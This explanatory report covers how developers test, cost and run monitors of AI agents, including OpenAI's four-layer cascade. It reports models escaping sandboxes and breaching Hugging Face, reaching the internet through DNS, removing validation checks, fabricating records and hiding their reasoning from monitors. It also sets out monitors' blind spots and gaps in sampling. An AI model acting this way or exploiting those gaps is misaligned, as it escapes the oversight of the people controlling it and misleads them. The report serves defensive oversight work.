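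Developers report a similar decline. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors. Mint's opinion piece *Caution* quotes OpenAI as saying that its ability to monitor GPT-6 Astra had "decreased" compared with the previous model. According to Xataka's *Lo más inquietante de GPT-6 Astra y Claude Fable 5.1*, the statement comes from OpenAI's safety evaluation of 3 September 2026, which compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Like AISI, OpenAI finds that newer models have more control over what they write in their reasoning.

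Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in several broader evaluations. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misalignment. Astra may misbehave less, but it is also harder to monitor, so the monitor may have missed more. The same uncertainty applies to flags for errors, so a developer can't judge a monitor by counting its flags.

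The decline also limits what can be concluded from the two reinforcement learning runs, since both produced models older than Astra. The Russian business magazine Инк describes a later OpenAI study of the changes from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The researchers attributed the loss of transparency to training methods, architecture and efforts to save computation, as well as greater capability. In some trials, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, so the researchers treat such control as an indirect sign of risk.

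AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. Nearly all of this evidence concerns misconduct, and no comparable series of results shows whether monitors are getting better or worse at finding unintentional errors. Errors in written steps should remain visible, and more capable monitors may find more of them, but the share of errors that never appear in the text could grow.

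### A test plan for an agent and its monitor

Published scores are therefore a poor substitute for testing a monitor on the agent it will watch. The plan below is for a developer who has one agent, one monitor and access to records of the agent's past work.

Developers can find real errors for testing a monitor in failed tasks, reversed actions, and users' complaints and corrections. If 1 per cent of runs contain a serious error, a developer would have to check about 10,000 random runs to find 100 of them. Searching the failures is much quicker, but it finds only errors that someone noticed, so the developer should also label a smaller random sample. Developers can plant errors of rare types to fill gaps, but they should score these separately because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

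For each error, a person should mark the first faulty step, the type of error and the evidence that the step is wrong. A second person should label some of the same runs independently, since even physicists and strong models often disagreed about where an error was in Yeadon and colleagues' experiment. Tests that the agent wrote should not decide the labels. In Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI warn that an agent's blind spots can also affect the tests meant to catch them.

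**Tests of an error monitor should include sound runs that look suspicious.** To check that the monitor was not just matching words, Guan and colleagues wrote cases in which a model mentions a hint and gives the hinted answer, but for other reasons. For the invented account-deletion trajectory, the developer could write a sound version in which the agent hesitates and corrects itself, but uses the right date, makes a backup and obtains the legal team's list. A monitor that flags both versions may be reacting to the subject of deletion or to the agent's hesitation.

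The developer should write the monitor's prompt and set its threshold using one group of tasks, then test the monitor on a separate group. Runs of the same task often contain the same mistake, so they must all stay in the same group. During the test, the monitor's input should not include the correct answer or anything else that would be unavailable in real use.

A monitor's results are best reported for each type of error, because an overall score can hide a serious gap. For example, in an invented test on 100 flawed and 400 sound runs, the monitor wrongly flags 20 of the sound runs, so its true-negative rate is 0.95 for every type of error.

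| Type of error | Errors in the test | Errors flagged | TPR | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | 40 | 38 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Misread tool result | 36 | 34 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Missing constraint | 24 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| All types | 100 | 84 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

This monitor fails to detect half of the missing constraints, despite its overall score of 0.80. If the agent's most damaging mistakes are of that type, the developer should improve the monitor or add an outside check before relying on it. Testing on more examples gives a more precise estimate of a monitor's detection rate. A monitor that catches 18 of 20 errors has a true rate between about 70 and 97 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to between about 83 and 94 per cent.

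**Runs that the monitor passed need continued checks.** Reviewing only flagged runs reveals false alarms but not missed errors. The sample needs to be large. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen unflagged runs and finds no errors, the share of flawed runs among all unflagged runs is probably below 1 per cent. If only 1 per cent of all runs contain an error, that result is barely enough to show that the monitor catches anything.

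**Test again after every change of model.** The researchers in the Help Net Security article point out that a new agent behaves differently as soon as it goes live, while the monitor goes on judging it by the old agent's behaviour until someone updates the rules. What to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| New monitor model, prompt or threshold | Run the new monitor on the existing test set and compare its verdicts with the old ones, case by case. |
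| New agent model | Collect and label new runs, because the old ones show how the previous agent reasoned and erred. |
| New tools or kinds of task | Add runs that use them, including errors in reading the new tools' results. |
| Chain of thought becomes shorter, or available only as a summary | Compare the monitor's results with and without the chain of thought on new runs. |

A new agent requires the most work. The old test set is also most misleading in this case, because an unchanged monitor will score about the same on the old records whatever the new agent does. Until enough new runs have labels, the developer can limit the agent to reversible actions or have a person approve irreversible ones.

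## Running monitors at scale and paying for it

A monitor can do well on a test set and still cost too much to run on everything an agent does. It has to read a lot of text, and people have to deal with its alerts and store and protect the records. Checks can also slow the agent down. The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented unless a source is named.

### The cost of reading

Suppose an agent works for 200 turns and each turn adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning, tool calls and tool results. A monitor that reads the finished trajectory once processes 400,000 tokens. A monitor that re-reads the whole history after every turn processes 2,000 tokens the first time, 4,000 the second time and 400,000 the last time. For n turns of t tokens, the total is

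t × n(n + 1) / 2

which comes to 40.2 million tokens, about 100 times as many. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so a run that is twice as long costs about four times as much to monitor.

| What the monitor reads | Tokens per run |
|---|---|
| The finished trajectory, once | 0.4 million |
| The whole history, after every turn | 40.2 million |
| The same, with earlier text cached at a tenth of the price | Equivalent to 4.4 million |
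| The last ten turns, after every turn | 3.9 million |
| The whole history, after every tenth turn | 4.2 million |

Caching means storing the results of processing the earlier text and reusing them when the next input begins with the same text. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, re-reading costs about a ninth of what it would without caching.

A shorter window saves about as much, but it hides the earlier steps. Caching also helps less with a moving window, because the input begins at a different place each time. In the invented account-deletion trajectory, a monitor given only the last few lines would miss the possibility that some accounts were under legal hold. Always including the original instruction and the list of unresolved flags can reduce this problem, and at 500 tokens per check it adds only 100,000 tokens over the run.

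A monitor that checks every tenth turn can still read the whole history, but the agent may take nine more turns after a mistake before the monitor reads it. An extra check before any action that is hard to undo would cover the worst of these cases.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take a million turns a day, and 0.1 per cent of those turns contain a serious error. The monitor has a true-positive rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent:

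real alerts = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

false alerts = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

If a person spends three minutes on each alert, reviewing the day's alerts takes about 545 hours, a full day's work for 68 people, and only one alert in 12 is real.

False positives account for almost all of the review time. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent would reduce that time to about 95 hours, while catching every error instead of 90 per cent would add only five hours. Grouping alerts by run has limited benefit because, if false alarms are independent, a rate of 1 per cent per turn would produce at least one in 87 per cent of sound 200-turn runs.

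An error monitor can avoid much of the human review by sending its flags to the agent. If each false flag makes the agent write 500 extra tokens, the day's false flags use about 5 million tokens instead of 500 hours of staff time. Someone should still check a sample of the agent's corrections, since false flags can mislead it. A monitor for deliberate misconduct can't send its flags to the agent, because they would reveal what it had detected.

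### Delay, storage and privacy

Waiting two seconds for the monitor's verdict after every turn adds nearly seven minutes to a 200-turn run, while waiting only before five risky actions adds ten seconds. An asynchronous monitor reads while the agent keeps working, which avoids the delay but lets the agent act on an error before the alert arrives. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) cites an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

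They also argue that logging everything soon becomes impractical. Their example is a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and check their credit histories. The bank would have to keep and process every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents.

The text takes up little space. At four bytes per token, the 200-turn trajectory comes to 1.6 megabytes, and 5,000 such runs a day come to 8 gigabytes. If the system instead saves the complete input to every model call, it stores the early turns repeatedly, and the daily total rises to about 800 gigabytes. Activations take up far more space, since a layer with 5,000 activations at two bytes each produces 10,000 bytes per token, or 20 terabytes a day. A company with access to the model's weights can save only the text and the probe's scores, then recompute the activations when it needs them.

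Processing and combining the logs is probably harder than storing them. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that the bank's records would be spread across several organisations that don't share them. ExecutiveGov reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also lists fragmented logging as an obstacle to monitoring deployed AI systems, along with a lack of accepted standards for monitoring tools and a shortage of specialists.

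Trajectories also contain whatever the agent has read, which at the bank includes identity documents and credit histories. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format for agents' records that sets from the start what companies log, who can read it and how long they keep it. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, says that when OpenAI monitors outside customers, it keeps its promises to some of them not to retain data, which can leave the monitor with less context.

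### The monitorability tax

A developer can also make the agent itself easier to monitor, for example by replacing a larger model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. In tests by Guan and colleagues, this caused little or no loss of capability but required more computation overall, a tradeoff they call the monitorability tax.

A rough rule shows where the extra computation comes from. The work of writing one token is approximately proportional to the number of parameters that the model uses, so

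computation ∝ parameters × tokens written

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a task in 2,000 tokens, and a model with 30 billion parameters needs 10,000. The smaller model uses 50 per cent more compute. It would be cheaper if it solved the task in fewer than about 6,700 tokens. Monitoring it also costs more, because the monitor has five times as much reasoning to read.

Guan and colleagues note that developers choose how much a model reasons when they deploy it. A company could therefore spend extra compute on a smaller model with longer reasoning only for risky tasks, and use the larger model with brief reasoning for the rest.

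Those tests did not measure honest mistakes, so it is less clear that the tax is worthwhile for catching them. A smaller model with the same average score may also make different mistakes, some of them more damaging. The fairest comparison would give both arrangements the same total budget for the agent and the monitor, then count the errors that remain after monitoring.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

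In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reviewed sessions after they ended. It checked the agent's reasoning and tool calls for conflicts with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules, and sent suspicious cases to people.

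Help Net Security reports that the monitor covers about 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. But according to Diario TI, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 10 per cent of the traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the faults they reported.

Reading each session once, at the end, is the cheapest arrangement in the table above, but it comes too late to stop an action during the session. Help Net Security adds that at both OpenAI and Anthropic, the risk score can arrive after colleagues have reviewed the agent's code or merged it into the main project.

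This kind of monitoring is aimed at misconduct, but it also finds honest mistakes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages, and it thought the instruction also covered monitoring notifications. The mistake had serious consequences, and a monitor could find it by comparing the agent's interpretation with the user's words.

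Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that a prototype monitor at Google DeepMind reviewed about a million tasks by coding agents. Google DeepMind says most of the events it flagged came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal, not hostile intent. A company that pays for a misconduct monitor may therefore get some error monitoring with it.

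### OpenAI's four-layer system

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after an incident in July 2026. According to the company's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), during internal cybersecurity evaluations its models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had not turned on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations. A separate security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. More monitoring would have covered the evaluations, but the company also needed to respond to the warnings.

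In August, OpenAI described a new set-up in which classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass possible problems to more expensive investigators. SecurityWeek reports that if staff could not show within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert was false, they had to pause the activity.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computation during development at 20 per cent, but also describes it as a fifth of a computing cluster. These are different amounts. An extra 20 per cent makes monitoring one-sixth of the total, while a monitor that took up a fifth of the total would add 25 per cent to the rest.

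OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the system as four layers. NDTV Profit gives the fullest account of how the layers work.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, tuned to catch as many problems as possible even if that causes more false alarms. The system passes on everything the probes flag and a random 5 per cent of the activity they don't. Diario TI reports that OpenAI takes this sample because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

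Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. It has the same context the agent had when it acted, and it checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. In OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and in internal use of Codex, its coding agent, this review happens at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its input. Since an agent can do a lot within one turn, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

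At Layer 2, an investigative agent examines the cases that the reviewer flags. It can read the monitored agent's earlier history, look up the purpose of an evaluation, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses one investigator for security, which looks for incidents that may need immediate action, such as a sandbox escape, and another for alignment, which looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate risk.

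Layer 3 applies to sensitive work, including training, evaluations and internal Codex use. It compares the agent's record with other evidence, such as network logs and earlier incidents. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person.

High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. But staff can be alerted at any hour only for the most advanced training runs. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from offering round-the-clock alerts everywhere, so alerts from most other work go out only in office hours and those from internal Codex traffic are switched off. In an earlier study, Guan and colleagues wrote that false positives from deception monitors were not a big bottleneck on internal Codex traffic, but this was anecdotal and the monitors have changed since.

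Monitoring also has to avoid teaching models to hide their reasoning, so when a monitor flags a sample during training, OpenAI keeps the sample and leaves its reward unchanged. Because the monitor's verdict doesn't affect that training step, training can continue without waiting for it.

### The replay and the September alert

To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the agents' behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this warning would have given its staff time to intervene.

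The result shows that the system can detect that particular incident. It is weaker evidence that the system would detect a future one, because OpenAI strengthened the monitors after studying this incident, and no outside group has published a check of the replay. A replay also cannot show whether staff would have acted on the alert.

An incident during live training in September is better evidence of that. A model used DNS queries, which normally look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. Detection and response both worked here, but one success is little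 evidence of how often the system fails.

Both incidents left traces in network activity that software can recognise. A misread instruction may leave none, so these response times are a poor guide to how quickly the same system would detect an unintentional error.

### What a cascade saves and what it misses

OpenAI's system is a cascade, in which each layer examines only a fraction of what the previous one saw. Suppose the probes flag 2 per cent of turns and the system also samples 5 per cent of the remaining 98 per cent:

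share sent to the reviewer = 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.069

The reviewer therefore reads 6.9 per cent of turns, most of them from the random sample. The probes add almost no cost, so the total is about 7 per cent of what it would cost to review every turn.

The next table applies this to the earlier million turns, of which 1,000 contain a serious error. It assumes that the probes catch 80 per cent of the errors, and that the reviewer has a true-positive rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

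| | Flagged by the probes | Random sample of the rest | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 20,000 | 49,000 | 931,000 |
| Turns with a serious error | 800 | 10 | 190 |
| Errors the reviewer flags | 720 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound turns the reviewer flags | 192 | 490 | 0 |

The cascade finds 729 errors, compared with 900 if the reviewer read everything, but it cuts human review from about 545 hours to 71. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the probes select turns that look suspicious, and the reviewer may raise more false alarms on those than on ordinary ones.

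The reviewer finds only nine errors in the sample, but that is enough to estimate how many the probes miss. The sample covers 5 per cent of the unflagged turns, so nine errors imply about 180 in all of them. The true number is 200, because the reviewer overlooks one error in ten. A developer who knows the reviewer's true-positive rate from labelled cases can correct for this.

The estimate of 180 is also imprecise. It is based on nine errors in one day's sample, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere between 80 and 340. A month of similar results would narrow the range to between about 160 and 200 a day. Someone must also remove the 490 false flags before making the estimate, or it will be far too high.

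Random sampling is a poor way to catch rare errors. If a disastrous error happens once and the probes miss it, a 5 per cent sample has a 95 per cent chance of missing it too. A repeated error must occur about 14 times, independently, before the sample has an even chance of catching it at least once.

Anthropic samples only 0.2 per cent of some of its internal traffic, according to Diario TI, and the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that traffic. At that rate, an error would have to occur about 350 times to have an even chance of being sampled at least once.

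Sampling also can't reveal errors that the reviewer can't recognise. If the monitor and the reviewer miss the same errors, the estimate of misses will be misleadingly low. The reviewer may also miss an error that depends on several turns if it receives only one of them. To find failures too rare to appear in ordinary use, OpenAI has other AI agents alter tasks and environments to provoke them. These audits have found models that removed validation checks blocking their progress, and models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

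OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the Layer 1 reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. Skipping them removes the risk that a probe misses something, but the saving is lost because the reviewer has to read all of this traffic. If a quarter of all turns skipped the probes, the reviewer would have to read about 30 per cent of turns instead of 6.9 per cent.

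OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on two other models in the same family, Terra and Luna. It acknowledges that part of the advantage arose because it had optimised the prompt for Sol. Developers should therefore write a prompt for each model before judging whether a cheaper one is good enough.

Anthropic has used a cascade to reduce the cost of its constitutional classifiers, which detect policy violations in a model's output. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the extra computation fell from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent when the company ran a light check on all traffic and kept the expensive analysis for what it flagged. If the expensive analysis still costs 23 per cent wherever it runs, it can cover at most

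1 / 23 = 4.3 per cent

of the traffic, and less once the light check has taken its share. The result shows how much a cascade can save, but it doesn't mean that OpenAI's 20 per cent is wasteful. Anthropic's classifiers look for prohibited content, while OpenAI's monitors investigate long runs by agents.

The method may save less when used to catch errors. A light check needs a feature that separates most bad cases from most sound ones, and the probes that Subhnil and colleagues trained to predict wrong answers did little better than a classifier that read the text. If an error probe has to flag 30 per cent of turns to catch most mistakes, the cascade will send the reviewer about a third of all turns once its 5 per cent sample is included.

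### The limits of human review

In most of these systems, a person makes the final decision about whether an alert is real. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's reviewers get through about thirty summaries a week. The cascade in the example would produce nearly 10,000 flags a week, so the later automated layers would have to dismiss or combine more than 99 per cent of them before people saw any. For most flags, a model would then make the decision that matters.

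Human review can also come late. Diario TI describes a false report that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. The company discovered it on 28 September, more than ten weeks later.

Adding staff doesn't fully solve this. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71 per cent of workers in cybersecurity operations centres experience burnout, and that analysts who face thousands of alerts a day routinely miss critical ones. Reviewers also need to know the subject of the agent's work. At the bank, a reviewer may have to judge whether the agent's decision about a client was defensible or discriminatory, which is hard to do in three minutes.

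Researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI point to another weakness. When an agent submits code for review, it attaches its own account of what it did and why. According to Help Net Security, the researchers concluded that reviewers who read this account tend to accept the agent's stated intent, which makes their review less independent. The researchers worked from public descriptions of how AI companies operate, so they didn't measure how often this leads reviewers to approve a mistake.

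Language models that act as monitors can have a similar weakness. Diario TI writes that, in an incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5, METR reported that the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50 per cent when it couldn't. A monitor that summarises the case for a person may also pass on the agent's excuse. The summary is safer if it begins with the instruction, the action and the relevant tool results, and gives the agent's explanation last.

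The Oxford and SaferAI researchers also describe how oversight can weaken through a series of reasonable decisions. Companies grant more exceptions to their permission rules, keep the same review requirements while the amount of code grows, and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Removing those rules is especially risky when the errors they cover are rare. A rule against deleting records under legal hold might catch nothing for years and still be useful. A developer can test such a rule with planted errors before deciding whether to remove it.

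An alert also has to reach someone with the authority to act. The researchers found no publicly named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model at the companies, although one may exist internally. Detection achieves little if nobody responds, as the June warning at OpenAI shows.

### Choosing how much to monitor

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies usually decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets, and should instead decide based on the risk of each use. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs much less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on loans. Agents are also taking more consequential actions. The share of their tools that can edit files, run code or carry out transactions rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026.

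The earlier stopping rule applies after a monitor has flagged something. A similar calculation shows whether it is worth running the monitor at all. A check on an action pays for itself when

q × d × r × L > m + f × c

where q is the chance that the action contains a serious error, d is the monitor's true-positive rate, r is the chance that the response comes in time, and L is the loss that a timely response would prevent. On the other side, m is the cost of running the monitor, f is its false-positive rate and c is the cost of dealing with a false alarm.

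Suppose q is 0.1 per cent, d is 90 per cent, m is 50p, f is 1 per cent and c is £20. The right-hand side is 70p. For the permanent deletion in the account-deletion trajectory, L was £50,000. If the agent waits for the verdict, r is 1 and the check is worth £45. For sorting the sales reports, L was £25 and the check is worth about 2p. With these figures, a check that always comes in time pays for itself when the possible loss is more than about £780.

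Speed matters as much as accuracy because of the factor r. A review 30 minutes after the session ends can't prevent a permanent deletion, so r is zero no matter how accurate the monitor is. The same review may be fast enough for a change to a draft document that nobody will read until the next day.

Diario TI reports that Google DeepMind proposes to measure monitoring by coverage, detection and response time. Coverage is the share of actions that the monitor checks, and the other two correspond to d and r. The three multiply, so if a company checks 99 per cent of its agents' actions, detects 80 per cent of the errors and responds in time to half of those, it prevents about 40 per cent of the harm.

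| Example of an action | Can someone undo it? | How soon does it cause harm? | Suitable monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising meeting notes | Yes | Slowly, if at all | Review a random sample afterwards |
| Editing code on a separate branch | Yes | Only after a merge | Review the whole session before the merge |
| Changing the settings of a live service | Usually | Within minutes | Check every turn, with an automatic pause |
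| Paying an invoice or permanently deleting records | Often not | At once | Make the agent wait for a full check, an outside check and, for large losses, a person's approval |

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restrictions on what agents can do work only against failures someone has predicted. They are replying to people who think developers should restrict agents instead of monitoring them. The two approaches also affect each other's cost. For example, if an agent can't permanently delete records, a mistaken deletion can be undone, so cheaper monitoring is enough.

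According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave. As the model gains wider access, the company relies increasingly on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. The need to monitor for honest errors may instead grow after release, since an agent that does real work has more opportunities to cause damage by mistake.

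A single run can need several levels of monitoring. In the account-deletion trajectory, an asynchronous check is enough for the count at line 5, but the agent should wait at line 18 until a monitor has read the whole record. Reading those 18 lines once would cost very little.
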